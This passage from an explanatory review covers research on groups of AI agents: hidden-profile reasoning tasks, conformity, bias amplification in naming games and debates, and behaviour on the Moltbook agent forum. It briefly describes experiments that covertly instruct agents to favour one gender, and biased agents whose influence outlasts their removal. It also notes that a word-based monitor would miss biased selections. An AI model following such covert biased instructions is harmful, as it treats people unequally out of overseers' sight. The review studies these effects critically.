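In all the experiments so far, every agent saw the whole question, so each could in principle have found the answer alone. Discussion should be more useful when the agents hold different pieces of evidence. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to test this in people. In these tasks, the facts known to the whole group favour a wrong option, but facts known only to individual members show that another option is better.

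Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice. But each agent also has one fact of its own:

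- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

Together, the first two facts mean the bridge is about to flood, and the other two suggest a fire on the route through the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which residents can still reach by its driveway. No agent can work this out from its own fact alone, and nobody tells the agents that the others have different facts.

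The researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, whereas single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. The agents could usually combine the facts once someone had mentioned them, but they tended to agree on what everybody already knew before anyone mentioned the other facts.

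People also do worse when they start with only some of the facts, even after discussion. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3% on the same tasks.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, with four agents choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. As in the evacuation task, the shared evidence supported the wrong option, and individual agents held the deciding facts. After discussion, each agent voted, and Anthropic counted how often the better option won a majority over 400 trials per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all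 the facts was right nearly every time.

Anthropic concludes that groups do better on this task as models become more intelligent. Li, Naito and Shirado found no reliable link between a group's performance and the model's size or its accuracy when it had all the facts. Versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. These results could both be true, because models may get better at solving problems and at drawing out what others know at different times. Mythos 5 is also newer than the models that Li, Naito and Shirado tested, and its result shows that the failure isn't inherent in groups of language models.

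Discussion can help even when scores on these tasks are low. A vote without discussion would almost always fail, because the shared facts point to the wrong answer. In the tests by Li, Naito and Shirado, the models' accuracy before discussion ranged from 8% to 22%, and discussion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 45 points. The tasks are also much more misleading than most real decisions. The researchers generated 57 of the 65 tasks with GPT-4.1, and kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at most 20% of the time before discussion and at least 80% of the time with all the facts.

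The comparison with a single informed agent is still useful to system designers. If all the evidence fits into one agent's prompt, dividing it among several agents and relying on them to share it is a poor choice. Discussion is worth considering when the evidence is too long for one agent to handle, or when confidentiality prevents any one agent from seeing all of it.

### How many agents to use

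When agents vote separately, accuracy often levels off as the group grows, but when they discuss the question first, it can fall. Li, Naito and Shirado found that larger groups were less accurate on hidden profile tasks. One likely reason is that agents repeat the facts they all share. In a group of four, an agent may read three messages about those facts for every one that contains something new, and in a group of ten it may read nine.

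In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Engelland (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy peaked early as agents joined the task and then declined. Engelland's explanation is that agents added after the peak bring information the group no longer needs and add disagreement.

Having each agent read fewer messages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each of their ten Qwen copies read only two of the others instead of nine, the rate at which copies adopted the most common answer fell slightly on mathematics, from 73% to 69%, and more on the exam, from 86% to 77%. Debate was no more accurate than revision alone in either case. These experiments don't identify a best group size for all tasks, but they suggest starting with a small group and adding agents only if tests on questions with known answers show an improvement.

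### Whether agents can recognise the right answer

A group could judge the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting how many agents gave it. This is easier in mathematics, where an agent can redo a calculation and find the mistake, than on some common-sense questions. One that Wynn and colleagues used is about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart". Agents can't establish by argument which of these the answer key marks as correct. This may be why debate lowered accuracy for every group on the common-sense test but raised it for six groups out of ten on mathematics.

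Having a checkable answer doesn't help agents that are too weak to check it. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, copies of a small Qwen model became much less accurate at arithmetic after reading one another's answers.

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. After debating mathematics problems, the copies of Qwen in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study reported an average confidence of 98% but were right only 56% of the time. The copies that were right were only 2.4 percentage points more confident than those that were wrong. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its answer, and found that models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. Giving more weight to confident agents would therefore do little to filter out such mistakes.

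Telling agents to be more independent doesn't solve the problem either. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer, then gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independent judgement. These agents adopted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. In a separate test, they used the answer key to choose agents that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of losing it. The same kind of prompt then raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Choi and colleagues got a similar result when they used the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers. Both methods relied on knowing which agents were right, which a real group can't know without some way of checking answers.

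If a system can reliably check answers, such as by running a program to see whether it works, revision alone may produce a right answer for it to find more often than debate does. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics problems, a perfect checker could have found a right answer among those of the ten Qwen copies 70.3% of the time after revision alone and 64.5% after debate. Voting was right 61.0% of the time after revision alone and 58.8% after debate, so the checker would have improved on voting by about nine and six percentage points, respectively.

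## Experiments on prejudice and preference in groups of AI agents

Many decisions, such as which of two equally qualified people to hire, have no right answer. Researchers can't score a group's accuracy on these, so they look at which options the group favours and whether agents working alone favour the same ones. The simplest experiments use meaningless options, so that neither knowledge nor prejudice gives an agent a reason to prefer one.

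### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list without seeing each other's pick. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, including what it and its partner had picked, but didn't mention a wider group.

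Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of three Llama models all settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents. When agents chose from ten letters, some letters won much more often than others. The order of the list can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled it for every agent at every meeting. When agents chose from the whole alphabet, A always won, because agents overwhelmingly picked it at their first meeting. But when the only choices were Q and M, agents with no history picked each about half the time, and the groups still settled on M more often.

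The bias came from how agents responded to their own history. They usually picked whatever their last partner had picked, but they didn't treat the two letters alike. The following figures are for Llama 3.1 70B at its third meeting:

| First two meetings | Picks M after a partner picked M | Picks Q after a partner picked Q |
|---|---|---|
| No match, then no match | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then no match | 93.6% | 84.1% |
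| No match, then match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Match both times | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If all these histories are equally common, an agent picks M 56.3% of the time at its third meeting, compared with 50.8% at its first and 48.7% at its second. From then on, agents meet partners who pick M more often, so picking M produces more matches, and M spreads.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can emerge among agents with no individual bias. Individual agents showed no detectable bias in their first pick, but the table shows that they were biased when given particular histories. The bias was therefore already present in each agent, and testing with an empty memory missed it. Even the first picks may have been slightly biased, since 10,000 trials can't rule out a bias of one percentage point. Testing an agent with the kinds of history it will have in use would reveal more than testing it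 with an empty memory.

Critics have attributed the results to data leakage, meaning that the models had already learned about such games from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the uneven choice among equivalent names. Familiarity with the game could explain why agents converge, but not obviously why they choose the name M.

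### From letters to words about people

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the same game with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. They recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. This made it practical to study groups of thousands.

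In groups of 24, playing the game sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference and sometimes created one where there had been none. It could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay" more often. The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Agents had nearly identical initial tendencies between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

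Larger groups were more predictable. As Flint and colleagues enlarged groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large enough one, so even a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses determines the outcome every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

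These experiments show how a preference can grow, but they don't measure unequal treatment. The agents were trying to match a partner's word, and a group that settles on "gay" hasn't treated any gay or straight person better or worse.

### Consensus among a thousand agents

Agents may also follow a majority when they gain nothing by agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly showed an agent all the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

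Groups of 50 agents became unanimous in all 20 runs when the agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, and in none when they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku. The conformity equation fitted nearly all the models without a bias term, so these models differed only in $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force.

The equation also shows why unanimity is harder in a larger group. An agent that sees everyone else agree picks the other option with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. A nearly unanimous group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. This is below one only if

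$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N,$$

which requires a majority force of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Unanimity became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. Among these models, all from 2024 or earlier, the more capable ones followed the majority more strongly. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but don't show that agents can cooperate on complex tasks.

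In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, several of the same researchers repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, where it matters more which side wins than it does with arbitrary options. In one case, 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups moved back to self-identification and others moved further towards biological sex classification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, almost every group ended up there.

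For other combinations, the starting point made no difference. Gemma groups always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always moved to the same side on the gender question. The conformity equation predicts when a group can stay stuck on the option its members are biased against. At $\beta=2$, for example, this can happen only if an agent facing an evenly split group picks its favoured option less than about 74% of the time. Similar calculations predict that groups of Gemma or Gemini could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs and groups of ChatGPT on about 30%. Further runs that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side agreed well with these predictions.

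The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned" only in the sense that it opposes the side it would choose if opinions started evenly split, and that side may itself be biased. The agents saw only a list of opinions without reasons, which may exaggerate how much the number of agents holding an opinion sways the others.

### Dilemmas passed along a chain

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted 70 dilemmas from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination by language models. They turned each into a choice of which of three candidates, of different ages, genders and races, should receive, for example, a kidney, a visa or a job. The first agent divided a probability of 1 among the candidates and gave a reason. Later agents read the dilemma and the earlier reasoning, then did the same.

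The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With the $k$ probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, their formula is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}(2l-k-1)\,p_{(l)}}{k-1}.$$

It gives 0 if all candidates are equally probable and 1 if one candidate has all the probability. In the paper's worked example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.267, and a later agent's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.400. These scores come from dividing by $k$, whereas the formula as written would give 0.4 and 0.6. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main results, which are ratios to the first agent's score. With three candidates, the sum in the numerator is $2(p_{(3)}-p_{(1)})$, so both versions measure the gap between the most and least favoured candidates.

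In chains of four identical agents, this gap grew for seven of eight models. With GPT-4o it rose from an average of about 12 percentage points to 16, and with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 40 to 58. With Gemini 1.5 Pro it fell from 22 to 18. Giving the agents the roles of doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant usually didn't prevent the increase. In a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, a "reflector" that re-examined the earlier analyses cut the score from 0.147 to 0.091, below the first agent's 0.116, but the summariser that came next raised it to 0.148.

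This measure's main weakness is that it counts any firm choice as bias. Suppose a chain gives 70% to a young man in one dilemma and 70% to an old woman in the next. It has favoured neither age nor gender overall, but its score is as high as if it had given the young man 70% both times. If the agents in a chain only became more confident as they read one another's reasons, the chain would therefore appear to become more prejudiced.

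Some choices also had defensible reasons. In the kidney dilemma, agents preferred a 50-year-old to patients of 80 and 90 because the younger patient would probably benefit for longer. In a hiring dilemma, they chose the only candidate who had launched a diversity initiative. The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender, so the experiment can't show how often they would do so unprompted.

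Li, Gao and Wang found that the final choices in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the Gini score, but showing that the chain made the treatment more unequal would require the same breakdown of the first agent's choices.

In another test, they added a sentence to a visa dilemma: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Without it, a Gemini model gave applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With it, the first agent in the chain gave 60%, 30% and 10%, and the next three gave 70%, 20% and 10%. The researchers say that neutral information triggered a bias and the chain then amplified it. But the sentence is an argument for the youngest applicant, and most of the change happened before any agent had read another's answer.

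### Whether mixing models helps

Li, Gao and Wang also tested whether different models would hold one another back. They linked several networks in which every agent passed its reasoning to all later ones, and divided the score at the end of each network by the first agent's score:

| | After 1 network | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini only | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
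| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both models | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

They conclude that mixing models doesn't prevent amplification. The ratios support that, but they don't show whether mixing made the final choices less one-sided. In a similar network, the first agent scored about 0.26 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini. Applying the ratios to these starting scores gives final scores of about 0.31 and 0.18 for the single-model groups. The mixed group's final score would be about 0.37 if it started with DeepSeek-R1, which is higher than either single-model score, and about 0.12 if it started with GPT-4o-mini, which is lower than either.

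Okawa reached a more favourable conclusion by fitting the conformity model to debates. The agents chose between two neutral symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should do a task such as arranging food or coordinating security. To test how strongly groups amplified a lean, Okawa artificially raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The group's final lean is the share of agents on one side minus the share on the other. Across the full range of these changes, groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek-V3) ended with leans from −0.7 to 0.5. Groups with one agent of each model ended in a narrower range, from −0.5 to 0.2.

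The range may have narrowed without the models correcting one another. The wider range includes the most extreme results of three different models, so averaging their leans would also narrow it. The midpoint of the range moved slightly away from neutral, from −0.1 to −0.15. Mixing models made groups less responsive to an artificial push, which is different from removing a bias they already had.

The two studies may disagree because mixing works differently when models lean the same way and when they lean in opposite directions. Okawa extends the conformity equation to mixed groups by averaging the responses of the different types of agent. For a large group with equal numbers of two types and a moderate conformity of $\beta J=0.8$, this gives the following shares of agents choosing the first option, where $h$ is each type's own bias:

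| Biases of the two types | First type only | Second type only | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction ($h=0.3$ and $0.1$) | 82% | 67% | 76% |
| Opposite, unequal ($0.3$ and $-0.1$) | 82% | 33% | 65% |
| Opposite, equal ($0.3$ and $-0.3$) | 82% | 18% | 50% |

When both models are biased in the same direction, the mixed group's bias falls between those of the two single-model groups, so using the less biased model alone is better. Equal and opposite biases cancel, but only if conformity isn't too strong. With $\beta=1.5$ and $J=1$, a group with equal and opposite biases tips by chance to one side, which ends up with about 88% of the agents. The average over many groups would look fair even though almost every group would be heavily one-sided.

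Neither study ran the experiment that would settle whether mixing models helps because their opposite biases cancel out. A researcher could measure each model's lean alone on every dilemma, then separate the dilemmas on which the models lean the same way from those on which they lean in opposite directions. If cancellation explains the benefit, mixed groups should be less one-sided than their least biased member only on the dilemmas where the models lean in opposite directions. The test needs a measure that shows direction, such as the probability an agent gives to the woman, because the Gini score is the same whichever candidate the agent prefers.

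### Temperature and early agreement

Sampling temperature affected bias in more practical tasks too. Okawa had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano propose investment portfolios, read one another's proposals and revise their own over seven rounds. At low temperatures, an initial preference for American assets became a consensus within one or two rounds. In a second task, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and at low temperatures they quickly came to favour GPT-3.5's. Higher temperatures weakened both biases and improved performance in both tasks.

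Part of this effect would occur even if the agents had no discussion, because copies of a model at a temperature near zero nearly always give the same answer. Higher temperatures may also reduce bias just by adding noise, since random choices are balanced even though they aren't well reasoned.

The fitted values for the Jane and John task also show that models differ greatly in conformity. DeepSeek had the strongest pull towards the majority. The GPT-4.1 models had a negative value, so they tended to move away from the majority. De Marzo and colleagues found strong majority-following in other models of the GPT-4 family, so conformity may depend on the version and prompt as well as the developer.

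Okawa also tried mixing temperatures within a group. The model predicts that this should help, because agents at high temperatures keep disagreeing after the others have settled. Compared with groups at a single temperature of 1.5, mixed groups had the following results, with standard errors:

| | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
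| Investment: return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: performance | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

Mixing did better in all four comparisons, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. The returns also cover only about five weeks. Both bias scores stayed near 0.9 even with mixed temperatures, so the improvement is small compared with the remaining bias.

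### Judges that argue

Groups of judges can have preferences that concern the form of an answer, not who wrote it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested four of them. They asked a judge which of two chatbot answers was better, then asked again after making one change:

- They swapped the order of the answers, to test for position bias.
- They lengthened one answer without improving it, to test for verbosity bias.
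- They added a claim that most people preferred one answer, to test for bandwagon bias.
- They told the judge to reason through the task before reading the answers. They call any resulting change chain-of-thought bias.

In the debates, a critic read the judge's verdict and responded, and the judge could then revise it. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after each change. The judge was R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, and the debates lasted three rounds:

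| Critic | Order | Length | Majority claim | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Same model as the judge | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.4% | 65.8% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7% | 64.4% | 67.5% | 64.6% |

Most of the drop came in the first round. Using a different model as the critic did not reliably reduce the damage. The Llama critic did less damage than a copy of the judge, but the other two critics mostly did more.

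Ma and colleagues interpret the lower figures as amplified bias, but those figures may partly reflect less stable verdicts. Suppose a judge ignores the order of answers but chooses at random on 30% of pairs. Its verdict will stay the same 85% of the time when the order changes. If debate makes it choose at random on 60% of pairs, that falls to 70%, although the judge still has no position bias. This could easily happen here, because the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Rerunning each debate with the same prompt would show how often verdicts change by chance, and counting changes towards the longer answer would separate verbosity bias from instability.

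A meta-judge, which reads the verdicts of several judges, did better than a debate. Its biases were about as strong as a single judge's when it picked the best of the existing verdicts, but weaker when it read them all and wrote a new one. The judges work separately and don't see each other's verdicts, so none is pushed to abandon its first view.

Ma and colleagues also added an agent that used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its inputs so that their order can't affect its choice. Adding this agent reduced bias in debates, where it had repeated chances to influence the verdict, and the benefit grew over the rounds. It made little difference to a meta-judge.

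### Biased instructions in a pipeline

The student-performance experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which researchers covertly told agents to favour one gender, allows another comparison. Besides the pipeline with three agents and a statistical model, they tested a single predicting agent and a pair in which one agent explained the data and the other predicted. The table shows how far predictions shifted in women's favour when every agent had the biased instruction:

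| | One agent | Two agents | Three agents and a statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that biasing several agents has a larger effect than biasing one agent in the same pipeline. But for four of the five models, the largest pipeline with every agent biased shifted the outcome less than a single biased agent working alone. The average shift was 0.25 for the single agent and 0.16 for the pipeline.

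The statistical model probably accounts for much of this reduction. It received no biased instruction, and the pipeline kept its prediction whenever the predicting agent agreed with it. When only the predicting agent was biased, the average shift was 74% smaller in the largest pipeline than with two agents. When every agent was biased, the shift was only 30% smaller, because the biased judge decided the cases where the two predictions differed. A component with different errors therefore helps most when the agent that settles disagreements is unbiased.

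The instruction worked best when it matched a pattern already in the data. Telling a single agent to favour women had a larger effect on the mathematics data, where women passed more often, while telling it to favour men had a larger effect on data from a Portuguese course, where men passed more often. The instruction mostly made agents more lenient towards the favoured group rather than harsher towards the other.

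### Like-minded groups that change their minds

Groups of agents that start with the same view don't always become surer of it, even though an echo chamber should have this effect. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello assigned all the agents in a group the same side of a polarising topic and had them discuss it over several turns. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen to which Aiello belongs, the agents often drifted away from their assigned view, usually towards liberal positions. Tests of the models in isolation didn't detect this bias.

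One explanation is that assigning an agent a view doesn't remove the model's own tendencies. The agent argues for its assigned position at first, but its later answers depend more on what the agents have written and on what the model tends to say about the topic. If every agent uses the same model, they all tend to drift in the same way. Once one agent softens its position, the others have a new message to agree with.

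The drift might also occur without any exchange of views, because a single agent could abandon its assigned position after writing about it for long enough. Comparing the group with one agent that continues alone for the same number of turns would separate these explanations. The direction of drift also varies. In three of the four models that El and colleagues tested with mixed political backgrounds, opinions drifted to the right. Both results could occur because agents move towards their model's usual position from different starting points.

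This is a serious problem for researchers who use groups of agents to simulate public debate. A simulated community of conservatives may not stay conservative, and they could mistake the model's own political leaning for an effect of the discussion.

### How a minority spreads its view

A few agents that never change their answer can sometimes win over a much larger group. Ashery and colleagues let groups settle on one letter, then introduced agents that always used another. When an ordinary agent still using the group's letter met one of them, the letters didn't match, and agents usually switch to their partner's letter after a mismatch. That agent might then use the new letter with another ordinary agent, so the letter can spread to agents that have never met a member of the minority.

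The share of committed agents needed to convert a group varied widely. In one case, a single agent (2%) was enough to convert a group of 48 Llama 3 70B agents. In another, with Llama 2 70B, it took a majority of 67%. Committed agents could more easily replace a letter that groups seldom chose than one they often chose. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the less popular letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough.

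Opinions can also outlast the agents that introduced them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* added 35 stubborn agents in favour of biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them. The 50 had adopted that view and kept it, even though none of them remembered earlier rounds, because each agent still saw the others' current opinions. When 225 stubborn agents instead argued against renewable energy, the group returned to its original view after they left.

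The abstract describes the agents needed for a permanent change as "small numbers", but 35 stubborn agents out of 85 is 41% of the group. The stronger lesson is that removing a biased agent may not undo its influence. Ganesh and colleagues also found that the ethnic gap in résumé scores remained after they deleted the biased instruction. An operator who finds a faulty agent would need to clear the answers it influenced and have the remaining agents decide again from the original evidence.

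Vocabulary and opinions need separate checks. Agents might adopt a minority's way of describing applicants without changing whom they select, or change their selections while their wording stays neutral. A monitor that searches only for loaded words would miss that change in selections. The naming game measures only the spread of words, and the experiments with opinion pairs measure only choices.

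### Who reads whom

The links between agents affect how far a preference spreads. When Okawa let each agent see fewer of the others' answers, groups reached a weaker consensus. The model predicts this, because the total pull on an agent grows with the number of answers it reads. Li, Gao and Wang similarly found that scores in chains of DeepSeek agents rose more when each agent read all the earlier opinions than when it read only the previous one.

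They also compared different layouts and concluded that connecting every agent to all later ones often produced the largest increase. However, their figures show a larger average increase in another layout, the spindle. In a spindle, a judge passes its reasoning to two specialists, and a summariser combines all three views. Two more specialists then read the summary before a final summariser decides. The last agent's score averaged 1.85 times the first agent's in the spindle and 1.65 times in the fully connected layout, and seven of the eight models had a larger increase in the spindle.

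The summary in the middle may be the reason, since both later specialists start from a single conclusion instead of separate opinions. But the spindle had seven agents and the fully connected layout had six, so the extra step could account for some of the difference. A fair comparison would use the same number of agents and give them the same amount of text to read.

Having fewer links between agents doesn't remove a bias they already share. It helps more against a bias that begins with one agent or an accidental early majority, because it gives the other agents time to form their own views. But it also slows the spread of good arguments, which may make it harder for one fair-minded agent to correct the rest.

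## Evidence from systems in use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents, the questions and what each agent read. In systems already in use, thousands of owners make those choices separately, and the agents run for weeks. Researchers can use records from these systems to check whether conformity and shared errors appear outside designed experiments.

Observations of AI systems in use are poor evidence of causes. If two agents on a public forum start to write alike, one may have influenced the other, or they may run on the same model, follow the same instructions, react to the same news or belong to the same person. Outsiders usually can't see which model an account uses, or whether its owner dictated the post.

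### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents post, comment and vote in topical communities while people watch. They typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook, reads the feed and decides whether to post or comment. Its owner can give it a personality in a file called SOUL.md.

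Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part changes the agents. They collected 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments up to 8 February, computed an embedding for each post, and ran four main tests:

- They compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.
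- They checked whether an agent's next ten posts resembled its best-scoring recent posts more than its worst-scoring ones. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random.
- They checked whether an agent's later posts became more similar to a post it had commented on. They didn't, compared with random posts from the same day.
- They published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

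Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence". They also found no sign that the forum was turning into an echo chamber. Its average topic settled within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before.

These tests could miss some kinds of influence. Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, so posts for and against a proposal can look similar, and the tests might not detect that agents had come to agree. The commenting test measures an agent's later posts, so it would miss an agent that agreed with a post in its comment and then returned to its usual subject. About 42% of all comments came from ten account names, so a few very active accounts may dominate any test that counts every comment equally.

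In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about votes. They followed 148,335 agents until 28 February and compared each agent's public self-description with its posts before and after its most upvoted post. For 71% of the 9,214 agents they could test, the later posts matched the description less well. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as drift caused by social rewards.

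However, they had no comparison group, and agents' activity matched their descriptions less well as time passed. On 9 February, agents flooded the forum with posts that created units of a digital token, and these made up 96% of that day's posts. Any agent that joined in would seem to drift from its description, regardless of its votes. Li, Li and Zhou's result is better evidence about votes because their data end the day before the flood and their comparison with shuffled scores controls for change over time.

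Feng and colleagues also found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 larger communities and describe them as shared norms. Some of these types may come from scripts, since token posts made up 57% of the whole dataset. But agents elsewhere on the forum did react to the large number of token posts, and complained about it in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it.

### Short conversations and their tone

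Agents on Moltbook had few chances to influence one another in conversation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Votes also carried little information, because 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

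There is some evidence of influence within a single exchange. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a language classifier to label the tone of 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments up to May. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. The table shows the tone of the replies, with a comparison in which the researchers shuffled the replies at random:

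| Replies to | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative text | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral text | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive text | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative text, replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

In the study by Ben Chaabane and colleagues, negative replies were about ten percentage points more common after negative text than in the shuffled data, while positive replies were rarer and neutral replies were no more common. The agents therefore partly matched the tone of what they answered, in both directions, although the paper concludes that they mostly neutralise negativity.

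Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Neither result proves that tone spreads from one agent to another, because some subjects attract negative or hostile language from everyone. There was also little sign of a lasting effect, since the tone of one day's posts predicted the tone of the next day's comments no better than it predicted the tone of the same day's comments.

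### How much people steered the accounts

Some of the behaviour that appeared to come from agents came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will interrupt that pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A ratio below 0.5 counted as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. About 82% of all accounts had fewer than five posts, too few to classify. Of the rest, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the remainder fell in between.

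Irregular timing is a weak sign of human control, though. If an agent wakes on a strict schedule and posts each time with probability $q$, its ratio is $\sqrt{1-q}$, so an agent that posts half the time it wakes scores 0.71 and doesn't count as autonomous. Outages can raise the score even more. Moltbook shut down after a security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account. If the shutdown counts as a gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for two weeks would score about 1.0, on the border of human influence.

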